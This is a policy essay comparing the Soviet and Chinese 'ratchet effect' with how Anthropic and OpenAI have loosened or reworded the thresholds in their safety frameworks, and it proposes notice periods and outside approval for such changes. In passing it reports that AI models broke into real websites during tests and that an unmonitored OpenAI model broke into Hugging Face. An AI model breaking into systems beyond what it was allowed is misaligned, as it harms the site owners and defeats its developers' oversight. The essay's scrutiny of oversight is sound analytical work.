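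The evidence that Soviet factories withheld output is mostly testimony, because there are no records of what a factory could have made. Joseph Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers and engineers for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) and described how factories hid spare capacity from their ministries. The economist Alec Nove reported a saying that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105% but never by 125%. Jan Bouwens and Peter Kroos had better data, from a retail chain, for *Target Ratcheting and Effort Reduction* (2011). They found that store managers who had sold well in the first three quarters eased off in the fourth, before the company set new targets.

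Soviet ministries also lowered targets during the year. Because they had their own plans to fulfil, they often did this for a factory in trouble, sometimes close to the deadline. A report that the factory had met its plan then revealed little about its performance. Managers, who gained little from doing very well, therefore had less to fear from doing badly. Eugène Zaleski compared plans with results in *Stalinist Planning for Economic Growth* (1980) and concluded that the Soviet economy had a stream of changing plans rather than a single stable one.

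China's growth targets rose in a different way, from one level of government to the next, as Li, Liu, Weng and Zhou describe in *Target Setting in Tournaments* (2019). For 2006 to 2010, the central government planned growth of 7.5% a year, the provinces' own targets averaged about 10%, and cities tended to aim higher still. Officials were competing for promotions that depended heavily on growth. If each level added a third to the target above it, 7.5% would become 10% for a province, 13% for a city and almost 18% for a county. Targets like these encourage false reporting. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that officials there had inflated economic figures for several years.

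### Where AI could have a ratchet

Safeguards are more likely than capability thresholds to ratchet upward, because a company can choose how much effort to put into them. Anthropic's current policy commits the company to maintain safeguards as described in its risk reports or report any change. A team that tries an unusually strict filter therefore sets a standard for later reports. The company also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost. Both rules are good for the public, but they give a developer some reason not to try or publicise a safeguard it may later want to drop.

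The ratchet effect is probably weak at Anthropic because the company chooses its own next target. When it met its goal for finding weaknesses in its filters, it took the goal off its Roadmap within two weeks, and it can replace a finished goal with an easy one. The effect would be much stronger if a regulator set each developer's permitted failure rate from the previous year's result.

British regulators reduced a similar problem in the 1980s by fixing utilities' prices for several years at a time, often five. A company that cut its annual costs by £1 million at the start of a five-year period kept £5 million before the regulator lowered its prices. If it made the same cut in the last year, it kept only £1 million. Companies therefore still had a reason to delay savings as a review approached. Five years is too long for AI, but a regulator could fix a safeguard standard for one year, or base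 it on what several developers achieve.

### Eight changes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Loosening a limit is harder to judge than tightening one, because a company may be correcting a real mistake. The dates of the changes and the stated reasons for them help in judging whether it is.

| Change | Timing | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests models every six months instead of three (15 October 2024) | A week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests | Loosened |
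| Anthropic stops treating early signs of autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards (same day) | The same | The level chosen in 2023 did not justify those safeguards | Loosened |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion (15 April 2025) | The day before o3 | It does not fit the company's definition of severe harm | Loosened |
| Anthropic excludes all sophisticated insiders from its security standard (14 May 2025) | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Misuse is likelier to come through a jailbreak than through theft | Loosened |
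| Anthropic replaces two AI research thresholds with one (24 February 2026) | Two weeks after saying that Claude Opus 4.6 was hard to clear | Part of a complete rewrite | Loosened |
| Anthropic rewords that threshold (2 April and 8 July 2026) | The second time, a week before the cut-off date for its August risk report | To capture the start of dramatic self-improvement | Clarified, but harder to cross |
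| Anthropic redefines its novel-weapons threshold (26 May 2026) | Seven weeks before the same cut-off date | To track the threat of concern better | Clarified, but narrower |
| OpenAI announces a rewrite of its framework (18 August 2026) | Eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical | Future models need broader safeguards | Interim rules tightened; final text unknown |

### Anthropic's early revisions

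Anthropic's 2023 limit on autonomous replication, with its 50% cut-off, lasted 13 months. In October 2024 the company turned it into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests and faster preparation. The company also removed the sixfold safety margin and the rule about spending 1% of training compute on elicitation. Its staff would make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running tests named in advance.

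Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Those are good reasons, and the same update also added a threshold for AI research. But by then the company had replaced what the original limit measured, its cut-off, its test procedure and the consequence of reaching it, and had kept the power to judge models and amend the rules.

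In 2023 Anthropic promised to define AI Safety Level 4, including the tests that would give warning of it, by the time it reached Level 3. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 seven weeks later. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the main version history did not explicitly mention the change, although a marked-up copy of the policy did. Anthropic, which had not published the warning tests, replied that it had defined the capabilities that would require Level 4.

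The security change in May had a more specific justification. The danger at Level 3 was that many amateurs would get hold of a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic could have made it just as plausibly a year earlier, when no model was waiting for release.

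### The AI research threshold

Until February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Version 3.0 of its policy kept only the higher one, which is defined as a dramatic acceleration of progress. According to GovAI, Anthropic no longer commits to making the argument about misalignment that the lower threshold required, though its risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

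Anthropic also changed the burden of proof for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under its 2025 policy, if staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. Under the current policy, the research threshold is met if the company determines that it is. The two rules can lead to opposite conclusions when the evidence is unclear.

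The change of rule mattered for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic estimated in November that capabilities were improving 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Zvi noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that 32 of 100 repeat estimates came out at 2 or more. Anthropic still judged that the model itself had not crossed the threshold, a conclusion it would have struggled to reach under the old rule.

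Anthropic described the April rewording as a clarification, but the earlier wording allowed two readings, and the new threshold is harder to cross than one of them. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, more computing power triples effective scale in a year and better methods triple it again, for a ninefold gain. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9).

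Suppose AI tools double the pace at which researchers improve their methods, so that methods contribute a ninefold gain instead of a threefold one. If computing power keeps growing as before, the total gain is 27-fold. That is only 1.5 times the old rate, since 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5. Methods would have to improve at three times their old pace to cross the threshold.

The July revision dealt with a subtler case, in which AI greatly speeds up research while other factors, such as a chip shortage, slow it down by the same amount. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because progress might continue at its existing pace. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. But if AI had been making up for a shortage that halved the pace of progress, that pace could double almost at once when the shortage ended, with no warning from the threshold.

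These edits did not keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. Its November disclosure, based on expected progress, came the day after it released Mythos 5.2.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic's 2025 threshold for advanced weapons covered a model that substantially helped a moderately well-funded state programme, for example by designing new weapons, speeding up existing work or removing technical barriers. The current version, CB-2, covers only the replacement of scarce experts, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred worldwide. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi considered this a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking only at that route.

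Some details of the new wording make it easier to apply. Anthropic specifies that the weapons could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 and that the team has millions of dollars. It also compares what the team could do with the new model to what it could do with the best AI of 2023. Without that fixed date, a developer could compare each model with the previous one and find each time that it added only a little.

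Version 3.0 also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons. It removed references to cyber operations too, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. GovAI found no explanation in the new policy and suggested that the company may no longer expect these risks to cause catastrophic harm. By August, Anthropic's models had broken into real websites during tests, and Zvi called the omission of cyber risks odd.

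### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four risk levels, and the company would not release a model rated above the second, "medium". It rated several models medium for persuasion, including GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so a rating one level higher would have blocked their release. The highest level for persuasion was for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

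In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing this risk before release and instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people use its models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned against companies downgrading risks just as their models seem to be approaching them. A safety researcher at another organisation thought the change was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon.

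In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. The company could have dropped the threshold and kept publishing the test results. Outsiders could then have seen whether its models were becoming more persuasive, even if no score could block a release.

The 2025 framework was stricter in some respects. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the new attention to misaligned models used inside the company as an improvement on the first version, which had barely covered them. But the same critique said the new text did not indicate how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards.

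OpenAI also left the most important requirements, the safeguards for a Critical model, unspecified. It was supposed to halt further development of any such model until it had specified them. It had not done so by August 2026, when Astra approached the threshold, so it had to write the rules while the model was on hold. The rules made OpenAI's practices stricter, but it wrote them knowing how much delay each requirement would cause.

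OpenAI also promised to revise the framework itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* noted that most of the text dated from 2023. On 1 September it was still using the existing framework to rate Astra, and no replacement seems to have appeared by early December.

### Whether the timing is suspicious

Developers release models so often that many edits to their thresholds will fall near a release by chance. Suppose a developer releases a major model every 60 days. An edit made on a random day has about a 13% chance of falling in the eight days before a release, and a 50% chance of falling within 15 days before or after one. The date of a single edit is therefore weak evidence of a motive.

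Late edits can also have an innocent explanation, because people often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first try to apply it. Anthropic's staff had little reason to ask what "doubling progress" meant until their models came close to achieving it.

The direction of the edits is more informative, because if a company were only correcting errors, some of the changes made just before a decision should lower the level at which a threshold applies. None of Anthropic's 2026 changes to the research and novel-weapons thresholds clearly lowered it, and several raised it. The sample is small and both companies have added requirements elsewhere, so this does not show bad faith, but it is a good reason to have someone else examine such edits.

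### Why some limits should change

The first thresholds were guesses about systems nobody had built. If Anthropic had kept the 2023 limit on autonomous replication, it might have had to apply expensive safeguards to models it no longer considered dangerous enough to need them. People who saw the company pause over a harmless model might also have taken the next warning less seriously.

Old limits can also be too lax. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face and so was not monitoring it. OpenAI's new rules address this gap by requiring monitoring of training and tests that involve tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, including models below the Critical level. GovAI similarly argues that frameworks have to change as the risks do and that the industry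 should not settle on one approach too early.

The case against revision concerns who is harmed by a mistake. Zvi accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for doing so when a decision is pending, because a company can always think of a reason why a rule should not apply to its own model. He thinks a company should accept some real losses to keep a rule, even one it now considers foolish.

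Zvi also doubts that companies treat thresholds literally. He expects a company to change or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model stays below it but is plainly dangerous. He thinks this approach has mostly led to sensible decisions so far. But a threshold used this way only guides the company's own judgment, so competitors and governments cannot plan around it.

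Much of this conflict disappears if a company can correct a rule immediately but must wait until its next model to apply the correction. Anthropic could have narrowed its security standard in May 2025 and still held Opus 4 to the old one. If the old standard was unnecessary, the harm would have been a delay to one model.

### Rules for changing the rules

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect. California gives a large developer 30 days after materially changing its framework to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. Neither rule gives the public time to object before a change takes effect.

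| Safeguard | What it would help prevent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period before a limit loosens | Last-minute changes for a particular model | Keeps a bad rule in force for longer |
| Outside approval | The company excusing itself | The outsider may lack expertise or independence |
| Published redline, a copy with every change marked | Unnoticed deletions | Does not stop a change, and is little use for a complete rewrite |
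| Fixed review dates | Changes prompted by a test result | Problems may not wait for the date |
| No loosening while a model is under test | Moving the line after seeing the score | Companies nearly always have some model under test |

A 90-day notice period would have affected most of the changes traced above. OpenAI would have had to assess o3 for persuasion, Opus 4 would have had to meet the older security standard, and Anthropic would have had to use the earlier wording of both thresholds in its August report. The delay would be awkward for a company that revises its policy as often as Anthropic, which issued five versions in the 134 days to 8 July 2026. The notice period should apply only when a company loosens a rule, so that it can still tighten one overnight, as OpenAI did for Astra.

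Requiring outside approval for changes to a threshold is the strongest protection, if the outsider can refuse. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust is an obvious candidate for this role, though the board now only has to consult it. A government agency would be more independent, but it would need enough staff to judge whether a change fixes a flawed threshold or just excuses the developer from meeting it.

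A fixed revision date works only if everyone is willing to wait for it. In August 1994, Britain's electricity regulator set new limits on distribution charges that were intended to last five years. A takeover battle then revealed how much spare money one of the companies had, and within a year the regulator had tightened the limits again. Customers gained, but the companies learned that showing strong results could bring an early revision. The fixed period was meant to prevent this ratchet effect.

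The ban on changing thresholds during testing needs a clear definition of when testing starts. Aviation uses the date when the manufacturer applies for approval. A new aircraft must generally meet the rules in force on that date, and an application for an airliner normally lasts five years. The regulator can add special conditions if the design has unusual features that the rules do not cover. An AI developer could similarly judge each model by the thresholds in force when its training began, and add stricter ones if the model turned out to have unexpected abilities.

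After any change to a threshold, a company could also publish two verdicts, one under the old wording and one under the new. Similarly, companies that change an accounting policy usually have to restate earlier figures so that investors can tell whether the business improved or only the accounting method changed. If Mythos 5 had passed under both definitions of the novel-weapons threshold, people would have had little reason to suspect the edit. If it had passed only under the new one, Anthropic would have had to explain why the old definition was wrong about that model.

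Anthropic promises to try to avoid making a Roadmap goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. The same principle should apply to thresholds, but the policy includes no promise against raising one simply because a model is about to cross it. The outside firm that reviews Anthropic's compliance each year could check such a promise by comparing the dates of the edits with the dates of the tests.
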